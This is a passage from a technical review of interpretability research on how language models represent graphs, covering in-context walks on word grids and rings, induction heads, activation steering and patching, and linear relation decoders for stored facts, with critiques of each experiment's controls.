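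The geometric measure describes the path of activations through the prompt, not the layout of the nodes. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations at three successive words, the curvature is the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. It is 0 degrees if the path continues straight ahead and 180 degrees if it reverses. Straightening is the average curvature at the first layer minus the average at a later one.

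In the middle layers, test sequences late in the prompt showed more straightening than early ones, by 1.16 standard deviations on the hidden grid and by 0.6 for sequences with withheld transitions. A map of the grid could produce this by reducing the angle between successive steps. Three unrelated vectors of equal length, at right angles to one another, give an angle of 120 degrees. On a perfect flat grid, the angle averages 60 degrees for a walk through the inner cells that never turns straight back.

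But straightening isn't specific to graphs, since Hosseini and colleagues also found it in ordinary text. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* links curvature to uncertainty about the next token in two other models, so straightening may partly reflect falling uncertainty. In a separate experiment on a six-by-six grid with one word per node, the grid was clearest in PCA plots at layer 44 of 46, whereas straightening was greatest in the middle layers. Comparing the distances between the hidden nodes' average activations with their hop distances would test more directly whether the model represents the grid.

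## Whether the model uses the grid in its activations

After a long walk over a grid of words, Llama-3.1-8B's averaged activations resemble the grid. Park and colleagues concluded that this arrangement lets the model predict the next word. In 2026 several groups tested that conclusion, some by altering the model's activations during a walk and others by giving models a new task on the same grid. They disagree about how much the grid contributes.

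### Solving the task by copying

Arditi offers the simplest rival explanation, in the ICLR Blogposts article on induction circuits. An induction circuit follows the rule that if B came after A earlier in the prompt, B is likely to come after A again. It needs two kinds of attention head. Suppose the walk has gone from "apple" to "bird" and later returns to "apple":

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the word just before it and adds information about "apple" to the activation. This works as a tag meaning "came after apple".
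2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head in a later layer attends to positions with that tag. It finds "bird" and raises its logit.

Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so every word copied this way is a valid answer. If "house" has also followed "apple", the circuit finds both words and the model can divide its probability between them. The circuit does not need a representation of how the whole grid fits together.

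To test this, Arditi gave Llama random sequences of 32 tokens, each sequence repeated once, and ranked its 1,024 attention heads in two ways. One ranking used the attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, which is where an induction head attends. The other used the attention from each token to the one just before it. Arditi then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model processed walks on the four-by-four grid.

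| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still clear |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Lost |

Removing the model's top induction heads left a clear grid in its activations but cut its accuracy by more than half. A clear grid is therefore not enough for accurate predictions. The model may still use the grid, because the induction heads could be the part that reads it. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid and most of the accuracy, which we would expect whether or not the model uses the grid.

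The ablations only partly support the claim, made in the abstract in the ICLR Blogposts listing, that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance. An accuracy of 0.40 is well above the roughly 0.20 that a model would score by spreading its probability evenly over the 16 words, and accuracy without the induction heads was still rising as the prompt grew. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 may account for the remaining accuracy, but the experiment can't rule out another mechanism. Without the previous-token heads, accuracy stopped improving.

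### One round of mixing

Arditi argues that the same tags produce the grid in the activations. They mix the previous word's vector into each activation, so a word's mean activation is roughly its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors.

Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers and applied this step once. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before the step and a clear four-by-four grid after it.

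The six-node ring shows why one step is enough. Random vectors put equal expected variance, 20 per cent, into each of the five non-constant patterns. Averaging over neighbours multiplies the circle by 0.5, the two-wave pattern by −0.5 and the alternating pattern by −1. Adding the original vector raises each multiplier by 1, and the variance grows with the square of the multiplier. Direct calculation gives:

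| Pattern | Directions | Multiplier | Variance per direction | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| Two waves | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Alternating | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The circle's share rises from 40 to 90 per cent. On the four-by-four grid, the same calculation puts 37 per cent of the expected variance in the first two components, whereas any two directions would hold 13 per cent before the mixing.

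Arditi also confirmed the explanation's prediction about single activations. When "math" came after "plane", its activation tended to lie between the average activations for the two words.

Arditi concedes that the toy calculation is much simpler than a transformer. A real head multiplies the previous word's vector by a low-rank matrix before adding it. That matrix can't be the identity and may change the vector a great deal. If each word's tag pointed in a direction unrelated to the word's own vector, the variances on the six-node ring would be 1.25 for each circle direction, 1.25 for each two-wave direction and 2 for the alternating one, so the circle would no longer stand out. The by-product explanation therefore holds only if the heads together preserve part of each word's original direction, which Arditi didn't measure.

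Arditi acknowledges that the timing is also unexplained. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Averaging over more occurrences can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues and Arditi both used a fixed window of recent words, which fills up long before the grid appears. The activations themselves must change as the prompt grows, perhaps through the gradual convergence described in the smoothing theory of Yang and colleagues.

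Finally, Arditi tested only walks on the four-by-four grid, where copying is enough to predict the next word. In the hidden-grid experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, the model favoured neighbours after transitions that the prompt had never shown. Copying an exact earlier transition can't explain that result, although similar word meanings might.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that the model both copies transitions and infers the graph's structure. They built prompts from 100-token segments, each taken from a walk on either a four-by-four grid or a ring of 16 nodes, and varied the proportion of ring segments. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words.

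They first fitted S-shaped curves to Llama's accuracy as the prompt grew. The fits implied that the model needs more evidence to infer the grid than the ring. They interpreted this as a preference for simpler structures, since listing the grid's 24 edges takes 96 bits, compared with 64 for the ring's 16. They expected no such difference if the model were copying.

But a model that copies transitions, and needs to see each one several times first, could easily take longer on the grid than on the ring. The grid has 1.5 times as many transitions, so each one appears less often in a walk of the same length. Because the two graphs have the same number of nodes, the ratio of their description lengths is also exactly 1.5, and the comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the ring's simplicity or from its more frequent repetition. Adding ring segments delayed the model's learning of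 the grid, but it also left fewer grid transitions to copy.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues base their second argument on PCA. When half the segments came from each graph, they found both the grid and the ring in the activations, in subspaces at right angles to each other. They argue that copying local transitions would instead give a single blend of the two graphs.

Mixing alone can produce two separate maps. For example, ten words can be arranged in two rings, one joining each word to the next and the other joining each word to the one three places on. If half the walk follows each ring, each word's average is its own vector, plus half the average of its neighbours in the first ring, plus half the average of its neighbours in the second. By direct calculation, this multiplies the circles of both rings by 1.25, four other patterns by 0.75 and the alternating pattern by 0. The two circles take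 up four directions, all at right angles, and account for 74 per cent of the variance, so PCA separates the two rings even though each word's vector is a blend.

A real grid and ring will separate this neatly only if the words are placed so that the two graphs' slow patterns don't overlap. Right angles are also weak evidence on their own, because principal components are always at right angles to one another. The paper plots the edges of both graphs over the same projections and leaves measuring the angles between the subspaces and the graphs' eigenvectors to future work.

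The energy figures are evidence against a strong map. For the ring, the normalised Dirichlet energy was 0.785 at short context and 0.828 ± 0.076 after 1,400 tokens. A better map would have lower energy, but the energy rose, although by less than the stated uncertainty. The table compares these values with others calculated directly for a 16-node ring.

| Vectors | Normalised energy |
|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 1.07 |
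| Neighbour average added at a quarter of full strength | 0.84 |
| Llama after 1,400 tokens | 0.83 |
| Llama at short context | 0.79 |
| Neighbour average added at full strength | 0.40 |
| Perfect circle | 0.076 |

In Llama, the vectors for neighbouring nodes were closer together than random vectors would be. But a single weak round of mixing is enough to give the same score, and full-strength mixing would give about half that score.

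### Patching and steering between grid and ring

Intervention experiments give stronger evidence that the activations matter. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used 200 pairs of grid and ring prompts and patched the last position's activation from the clean prompt into the corrupt one. The effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30, where 1 means a complete transfer.

To rule out copying, they looked separately at "held-out" edges, which did not appear in the corrupt prompt. The logit contrast for these edges rose from −2.8 at layer 16 to 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. They conclude that the patched activation helps the model predict these edges.

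However, the paper's appendix counts an edge as held out when it is missing only from the corrupt prompt. The patched activation comes from the clean prompt, where a 1,400-word walk crosses each edge of a four-by-four grid dozens of times. By the last layers of that run, an induction circuit may already have copied the neighbour's name into the activation, and patching would then carry the name into the corrupt run. A test of whether the model infers an edge would have to omit that edge from both prompts.

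To steer the model, they computed the grid-minus-ring vector from 1,000 prompts of each kind and added multiples of it to the activations on new ring prompts. The table gives the share of the grid–ring contrast that this recovered, averaged over layers 20 to 28.

| Strength | Real vector | Random vector of the same length | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
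| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The controls are good and show that the direction of the vector matters. But adding the whole average difference between grid and ring prompts (a strength of 1) recovers only 9 per cent of the contrast, and recovering 44.9 per cent takes five times that difference.

Even a recovery of 0.449 could mean that the steering vector just weakened the ring predictions, without raising the grid predictions. The contrast is the average logit of the current word's grid neighbours minus that of its ring neighbours. Suppose it is −8 in a ring prompt and +8 in a grid prompt. A vector that made the two averages equal would bring the contrast to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5. Weakened ring predictions are a plausible explanation because a word has up to four neighbours on the grid but only two on the ring, so next-word predictions should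 be less certain in a grid prompt. This would also fit the finding that logits for held-out edges were much harder to steer. Reporting the logits of the grid neighbours and the ring neighbours separately would show whether the grid predictions also rose.

### Removing the grid or moving along it

A more direct test is to remove the map and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (March 2026) first reproduced the grid in Llama, then found matching pictures for several other graphs, including one that looked like a flattened view of a three-dimensional shape.

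Ransome also compared the plane of the first two components across repeated runs. The planes were very similar when the same words stayed in the same places, but barely aligned when those words were moved, which Ransome hadn't expected. Mixing explains this well, because the grid's horizontal direction is roughly a sum of the word vectors, each weighted by its word's horizontal position. Moving the words changes the weights and therefore the direction, so the model doesn't seem to have fixed directions for "left" and "right".

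For the ablation, Ransome kept the words in the same places, combined the planes from ten runs, and found three directions that captured 93.3 per cent of their variation. Removing these directions lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing both the heads and the directions lowered it to 20, which is chance level. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model.

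The drop of 20 points shows that the three directions carry information the model needs. But these directions are made from the words' own vectors, so removing them also makes the words harder to tell apart and damages the tags that an induction circuit uses. This would hurt even a model that only copied earlier words and didn't use the grid. The random control is too weak to rule out this explanation, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1 per cent of the variance on average, whereas PCA picks the directions in which the words differ most. A fairer control would remove the same amount of variance from directions that distinguish the words but don't follow the layout of the grid.

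In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations across the map instead of removing it. They gave Llama walks on a five-by-five grid, averaged the last-position activation for each word, and fitted a smooth curved surface through the 25 averages. They fitted a second surface to the model's output probabilities. The correlation between distances along the two surfaces was 0.99, but it was 0.90 when they used straight-line distances between the activations.

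They then replaced the activation with each point along a path in turn. When the path followed the surface, the predictions moved smoothly through the intermediate grid positions, and moving along one dimension of the grid hardly changed the predicted position along the other. When the path was a straight line between two words, the predictions jumped from one end to the other.

This is good evidence that the last activation controls which word's neighbours the model predicts. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the layout, because the surface passes through the average activation of every word. A path along the surface from the first word in a row to the third goes through the second word's average activation, where the model should predict the second word's neighbours anyway, while a straight line from the first to the third misses it. A surface fitted through the same 25 averages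 with the words in shuffled positions might give equally orderly transitions in the shuffled order. If it did, the smooth steering wouldn't depend on the grid.

Arditi showed that next-word prediction relies heavily on copying heads and that a single round of mixing can produce the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues, Ransome, and Wurgaft and colleagues showed that changing the relevant activations changes the predictions, so the model uses information in them. None of these experiments distinguishes a model that uses distances on the grid from one that identifies the current word and looks up which words have followed it.

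### Using the grid for something new

A task that copying can't solve would better show whether the model uses the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues set such tasks in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if we can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response, and "flexibly deployable" if the model can use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. They tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

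Their first experiment changed only the format of the prompt. In the "prefilled" version, the walk was part of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the "instruction" version, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its answer. The models predicted valid words reliably in the first version but did poorly in the second, and a longer walk didn't help. The models' activations matched the graph about equally well in both versions.

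Copying would explain this difference. In the prefilled version, the last token is the current word, so an induction head can directly look up what followed that word earlier. In the instruction version, other tokens come between the walk and the answer, so the model has to find the walk's last word before it can do this lookup. This extra step doesn't depend on the quality of the map.

The second experiment used a task called adaptive world modelling. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two cells down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. For both the one-step and two-step rules, the best results were about 40 per cent, on the four-by-four grid.

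Those scores are close to what shortcuts would give. For the one-step rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that naming a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. They give no baseline for the two-step rule, but we can work one out from the design. A four-by-four grid has eight such pairs, which use each of the 16 words exactly once. The prompt shows six pairs and the first word of a seventh, so three words are left, and one of them is the answer. Guessing among those three would also be right a third of the time.

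Some models scored above 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the low scores didn't come mainly from failing to understand the rule. The activations of the same words also matched the grid less well in the example pairs, where the models needed the map, than in the walk. Mixing predicts this too, because the words in the examples no longer follow their grid neighbours, so a previous-token head has no neighbour to add.

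Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models on walks of 1,500 words. With explicit coordinates, both Gemini models were nearly perfect. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. Much stronger models have appeared since these were released in 2025, so the scores may not hold for current systems.

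These experiments show that a model can have a good map of the grid and still fail to use it for a new task. They don't rule out that the model uses the map during the walk in a way that doesn't transfer.

### Learning to use the grid from other examples

The models' failure depended partly on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. The demonstrations used graphs of the same shape as the question's, but with different fruits in different places, so the model couldn't copy the answer from them. Accuracy on the two-step rule rose in all three Qwen3 models they studied most closely, on grids, a triangular lattice and a torus (a grid whose opposite sides join). Demonstrations with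 differently shaped graphs also helped.

Adding demonstrations didn't improve the model's map of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues fitted a probe that projects each word's activation onto two directions (four for the torus) and predicts that two words are neighbours if their projections are close together. The probe worked about equally well with any number of demonstrations, and the normalised energy of the walk hardly changed. But the probe needed different directions when the prompt included demonstrations, since one trained on those prompts failed on prompts without them. The words in the example pairs also came to match the grid more closely, and at the last token the model shifted some attention from the example pairs to the walk.

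They then erased the probe's directions from the activations in the question's walk, at every layer, and repeated the fitting and erasing 20 times in case the model kept a copy elsewhere. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions, a much fairer comparison than Ransome's. Erasing the probe's directions reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the gap was larger with demonstrations than without. They conclude that demonstrations lead the model to make greater, "though still partial", use of its representation of the graph.

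This is the best evidence so far that a model can use graph information from a walk for more than continuing the walk, but it doesn't show what form that information takes. The probe detects only neighbours, and mixing makes neighbours easy to find. After one round of mixing on the six-node ring, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2.5 or 3 between other pairs, so even a random projection tends to put neighbours closer together. Erasing what the probe finds would therefore damage the information whether the model stores it as a list of neighbours or as a map.

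A model could also do well on this task using only a list of neighbours. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from eliminating words that the examples have already used. On the four-by-four grid, elimination leaves three candidates. If only one of them is two steps from the question's word, the model can find the answer by looking up neighbours twice, without any information about which way is down. Researchers could rule this out by testing only questions where at least two of the remaining candidates are two steps away. Only the direction of the move would then identify the answer, so the model would need information about how the words are laid out.

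## Facts as labelled edges in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a graph whose edges have labels and directions. The fact that Paris is the capital of France becomes an edge labelled "capital of" from Paris to France, which researchers write as a triple of subject, relation and object. Language models learn many such facts in training, so their vectors for people, cities and companies might encode this graph.

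Neural networks learned labelled graphs long before transformers. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relation such as "father" or "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Its vectors for people learned to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, although these properties were not given in the training data. Generation and branch roughly fix a person's place in the tree, so this is an early example of node vectors that reflect a graph's layout.

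### One affine map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject to an object. They approximated everything the model computes in between with one affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each relation:

f(s) = Ws + b.

Here s is the residual stream at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and f(s) estimates the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object.

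They computed W without training, by running the model on eight example facts and finding the Jacobian for each, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the final vector responds to small changes in s. W is the average of the eight Jacobians J, and b is the average of the true final vector minus Js. This W underestimates how much the final vector changes from one subject to another, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in the four relations they checked, so they multiplied W by a constant β.

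In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) rewrite the formula to show what β does. The estimate is the average final vector of the eight examples, plus β times a correction for how the new subject differs from them. If β is too small, the average dominates and almost every subject gets the same answer.

Hernandez and colleagues tested faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which f(s) gives the same first token as the full model. To test causality, they used W to calculate a change in s that should produce a different object, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and checked whether the model's answer switched.

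On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, faithfulness was over 60 per cent for almost half of the 47 relations. Causality was higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation, which is good evidence that the model uses the information W extracts. The causality scores may be inflated, because the layer and the rank of the inverted matrix were chosen separately for each relation to maximise them.

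The clearest failure was the relation from a company to its chief executive. No linear method scored above 6 per cent, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. Most of the other failures also had people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there are too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

Rohweder and colleagues found that they could predict much of this variation without using the relation. On OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness was 87.5 per cent for a country's capital but 7.5 per cent for a person's father. They built a general readout from the prompt "{} is known for" and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A relation therefore seems to decode linearly when its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector.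 The number of possible answers also matters. The gender of a name, which has few possible answers, decoded better than the readout predicted, while fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have many, decoded worse.

### Decoders that read properties

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether each decoder was specific to its relation by applying it to the subjects of every other relation. Many decoders were interchangeable. For example, the decoders for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and character traits each scored about 0.65 on all three relations. The occupation decoder scored higher on traits than the trait decoder did.

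With only two possible answers, 0.65 is weak evidence by itself. Relations whose answer is a country give better evidence, because they have many possible answers and their decoders also worked on one another's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that a decoder extracts a broad property, such as "country", from whatever subject it receives. Some overlaps had a more trivial cause. For example, the decoder for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "greatest" often starts with the same token as "great".

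The 47 decoders were also highly redundant. Stored separately, they have about 788 million entries. Christ and colleagues trained a compact model that generates all 47 matrices from shared parts, and versions with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the Jacobian decoders. The compact model had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the correct answers, while the Jacobian method used only eight examples. On held-out subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the compact model averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer.

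It could produce a decoder for a new relation only if its training set contained a nearly interchangeable relation. Arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" were an exception, and it averaged 0.96 on those not in its training set.

A decoder that works equally well for two relations can't contain the edges of either, so it must be selecting among facts already in the subject's vector.

### Subject vectors built from their answers

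*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* makes this picture precise with N entities and R relations. Each relation assigns every entity a different answer from the same pool of N possible answers. Given a subject and a relation, the model has to output the answer.

The construction gives every entity a short code of +1s and −1s. A subject's vector has one slot for each relation, and each slot holds the code of that relation's answer, so the vector is a sum of attribute vectors placed in separate slots. The relation's token contributes only its number, j. Attention adds the two vectors together, and a feed-forward block then computes, for each entry v in slot i,

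ReLU(v − 2|j − i|) − ReLU(−v − 2|j − i|),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the slot that matches the relation, the penalty 2|j − i| is zero and v comes out unchanged. In every other slot the penalty is at least 2, which pushes both terms below zero, so nothing comes out.

Take two relations, "born in" (number 1) and "works in" (number 2), and four cities with the codes Oslo (1, 1), Rome (1, −1), Lima (−1, 1) and Cairo (−1, −1). Ana was born in Oslo and works in Lima. If the question is where Ana works, the calculation is:

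| | Slot 1: born in | Slot 2: works in |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's vector | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Adding the slots gives (−1, 1). The dot product of this vector is 2 with Lima, 0 with Oslo and Cairo, and −2 with Rome, so the model answers Lima. With "born in", the penalties swap and the model answers Oslo. The feed-forward block contains no facts about Ana. We could add a thousand more people without changing the block, as long as each had a suitable vector.

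The paper proves that 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions are enough. Total storage doesn't shrink, because every subject still needs its own vector, but the facts are stored in the token table instead of the feed-forward block.

The paper reports a test of whether training finds this solution, using one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 entities. With 16 relations, the formula gives 1,153 dimensions, but the trained models memorised every fact with 128. When the token table was frozen at its random starting values, they needed at least 512. A linear map fitted for each relation could read the answers from the learned subject vectors almost perfectly, even for subjects left out of the fit.

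The best evidence that the block is a selector comes from replacing all the facts. The paper froze the trained model, drew new random facts, and calculated subject vectors from which the old linear maps could extract the new answers. The frozen model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. A feed-forward block that stored the original facts as a lookup table would have done no better than chance.

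The errors of models that were too small fit the same account. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, accuracy was 59 per cent, and 84 per cent of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. Random errors would be of this kind 0.37 per cent of the time. A model with frozen vectors and similar accuracy made this kind of error 39 per cent of the time.

### Chains of facts

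Answering a question such as "who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires following two edges. With R = 16 relations, there are 256 two-step questions about each subject and 65,536 four-step questions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives two ways to answer k-step questions in a single pass. The subject's vector can store the answers to all Rᵏ questions in advance, or each layer can contain a lookup table whose width grows with N times R. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that a model needs either a large subject vector or wide lookup tables, although the bound is loose for vectors of intermediate size.

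Writing out the intermediate answers removes the problem. Once the model has written the wife's name, the token table supplies her vector, which contains the code for her mother. One layer and about R log N + k dimensions are then enough for any number of steps. In experiments with 2,048 entities and 256 dimensions, models that wrote out the steps had nearly perfect accuracy even with four steps and 16 relations. Without the written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps or relations grew.

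A model can also learn both facts needed for a two-step question and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, plus a large set of two-step questions. They kept 5 per cent of the facts out of the two-step questions, so those facts appeared in training only on their own. The model reached over 80 per cent accuracy when one of these facts was the first step of a question, but almost always failed when one was the second step.

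Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which layers store the facts. The model identifies the middle entity by layer 5, so the second step has to happen in the layers above. But it answers single-fact questions mostly in the lower layers, so the upper layers never store facts that appear only in those questions. When the top and bottom halves of the network shared their weights, accuracy rose to 97 per cent for two-step questions where only the second fact had appeared solely in single-fact questions, and to 84 per cent where both had. A model may therefore recall an edge perfectly on its own but be unable to use it as the second step of a path.

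### Layer-by-layer tests on pretrained models

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* also looked for linearly encoded answers in five pretrained models, which had from 0.5 billion to about 14 billion weights. For each relation and layer, the paper fitted an affine probe to map the subject's activation to the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer's first token. This is more demanding than predicting the final activation, which is what Hernandez and colleagues did. It trained each probe on 80 per cent of the subjects and tested it on the rest.

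The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, 0.5 if it ranks second, and so on. The average at the best layer was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. The paper places the best layer about 50 to 80 per cent of the way through the network, but the individual results are more scattered. In the smallest Qwen model the best layer was always the last, and in Phi-4 it was layer 12 of 40 for people.

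The probes scored 0.44 for people at layer 0, before the model had done any processing. They had not been trained on these subjects, so much of that score probably comes from common answers and from clues in the names, such as an Italian first name, which suggests that the person's native language is Italian. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence that the model adds facts to the subject's vector than the 0.69 alone.

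The paper used a language model to compile these facts, so it repeated the test on T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text. For each model, it kept only the facts for which the right first token was among the model's top three predictions. The probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Scores peaked about three quarters of the way through all three models. In the two Llama models, the probes were right about 85 per cent of the time on languages spoken but only 30 to 35 per cent on place of birth, which has many more possible answers.

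The paper includes no interventions on these pretrained models and describes this evidence as only correlational. The selector mechanism has been tested in small models but is still a hypothesis for large ones.

### Perfect decoding without a map

Noroozizadeh and colleagues, working on unlabelled graphs, used "geometric" to mean that the arrangement of the vectors related nodes that never occurred together. The word has a weaker sense here, which is that each vector contains the answers for its own node, whether or not the vectors form a map of the graph.

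A ring of six nodes with two relations, "next" and "previous", shows the difference. Each node has a code of length 1 at right angles to the other codes, and its vector has two slots, which hold the codes of the next and previous nodes. A linear decoder can recover either relation for every node by copying the matching slot, so both decoders are perfectly faithful. But any two of the six vectors have a dot product of zero, so the nodes are all equally far apart and are not laid out in a ring.

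If the nodes lie on a circle instead, "next" is a rotation by 60 degrees, which is also linear and perfectly faithful. Faithfulness doesn't distinguish the two cases because it is measured on each subject separately, without comparing different subjects' vectors.

Applying the decoder twice would distinguish the circle from slots. On the circle, two rotations lead to the node two steps ahead. With slots, the first application produces the code for an answer, which isn't a subject vector and can't go back into the decoder. The decoders Hernandez and colleagues fitted can't be applied twice either, because they map a middle layer to the final one.

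Zhang and colleagues did compare different entities. For each entity, they took the layer-5 activation at the point where the model has just identified it and averaged this activation over the facts that lead to the entity. They then compared the cosine similarity of each pair's averages with the overlap between the two entities' neighbourhoods in the graph. Similarity was higher for pairs that shared more incoming neighbours, incoming edge labels or outgoing neighbours. Sharing outgoing edge labels made almost no difference.

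As with the grid of words, averaging alone could explain the results for incoming edges. The researchers recorded the activation at the token of the incoming relation, so two entities that share many incoming edges could have similar averages even if the model had learned nothing about the graph. The result for outgoing edges is harder to explain this way, because the target entities don't appear in the input. But it is based on few pairs, since with 20 random targets each among 2,000 entities, only about one pair in a thousand shares three or more. All four comparisons involve only direct neighbours, so they are at most evidence of local structure.

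### Changing one fact on a ring

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, found rings in a model trained on labelled edges and tested how changing a single fact affected them. Their graph arranged 2,048 entities in three rings, each in a different random order. On each ring, eight relations linked an entity to those one to four steps away in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on random walks recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the ring, and plots of its activations showed the entities in ring order.

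They then used ROME, a method that alters a model's weights to replace one fact with another. In one series of edits, they replaced a correct answer with an entity one to four steps away from it on the same ring. They measured the distortion as

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖,

where D is the table of distances between all pairs of entities, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The table gives the results for relations on a ring that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

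| Steps from old answer to new | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

The effect of edit distance is good evidence that the ring matters. In a lookup table with arbitrary vectors, changing an answer by one step or by four would make no difference. If nearby entities have similar vectors, a one-step edit needs a smaller change than a four-step edit.

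It is less clear that the damaged layout caused the loss of accuracy. The edit changes the weights, which could harm the layout and the predictions separately. The other rings lost about as much accuracy as the edited one, although their orders are unrelated to that ring's, so a large edit seems to corrupt the model in general. Nishi and colleagues consider their results compelling evidence of a causal link, but not formal proof.

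The distortion score has a weakness too, because doubling every distance gives R = 1 without changing the shape of the layout. If the values in the table are plain ratios, as the formula implies, scores above 20 mean that distances grew about twentyfold or more overall. Much of the distortion could therefore come from longer vectors. The plots of broken rings don't show whether it does, because the researchers used the model's outputs to choose which points the plotting method should treat as neighbours, so wrong predictions alone could make a ring look broken.

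A similar pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B Instruct when researchers inserted 36 false facts about the order of the months. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the less the month vectors resembled a ring and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. To separate the effect of the layout from other damage done by the edits, a researcher could leave the weights alone, rearrange the activations only along the ring directions, and see which facts change.

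### Facts stated in a prompt

Facts can also appear in the prompt, for example "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." When asked a question about Bob, the model could find the fact by his name, as in a knowledge graph, or by the fact's place in the list. Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that the activation after the question mainly encodes the fact's place in the list.

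Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and measured how it changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second. Zhou calls the average of this change over many lists an ordinal vector. Adding it to a question about the first fact in a new list, with different names and foods, often made the model answer with the second fact instead. With lists of four facts, these vectors produced the intended answer 84 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 36 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced it.

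The model's activations reflect the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The activation after a question about Carol was closer to the typical activation for second facts in at least 96 per cent of cases in all three models.

In lists of up to eight facts, the average activations for the first fact, the second and so on formed an ordered chain. If a prompt lists the edges of a chain graph from one end to the other, activations recorded after questions about them could form a chain because of the list order alone. Shuffling the edges separates the effect of list order from that of the graph. Zhou's result concerns the activation after the question, so it doesn't rule out a map in the activations at the entities' own names.

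### Checking against an incomplete graph

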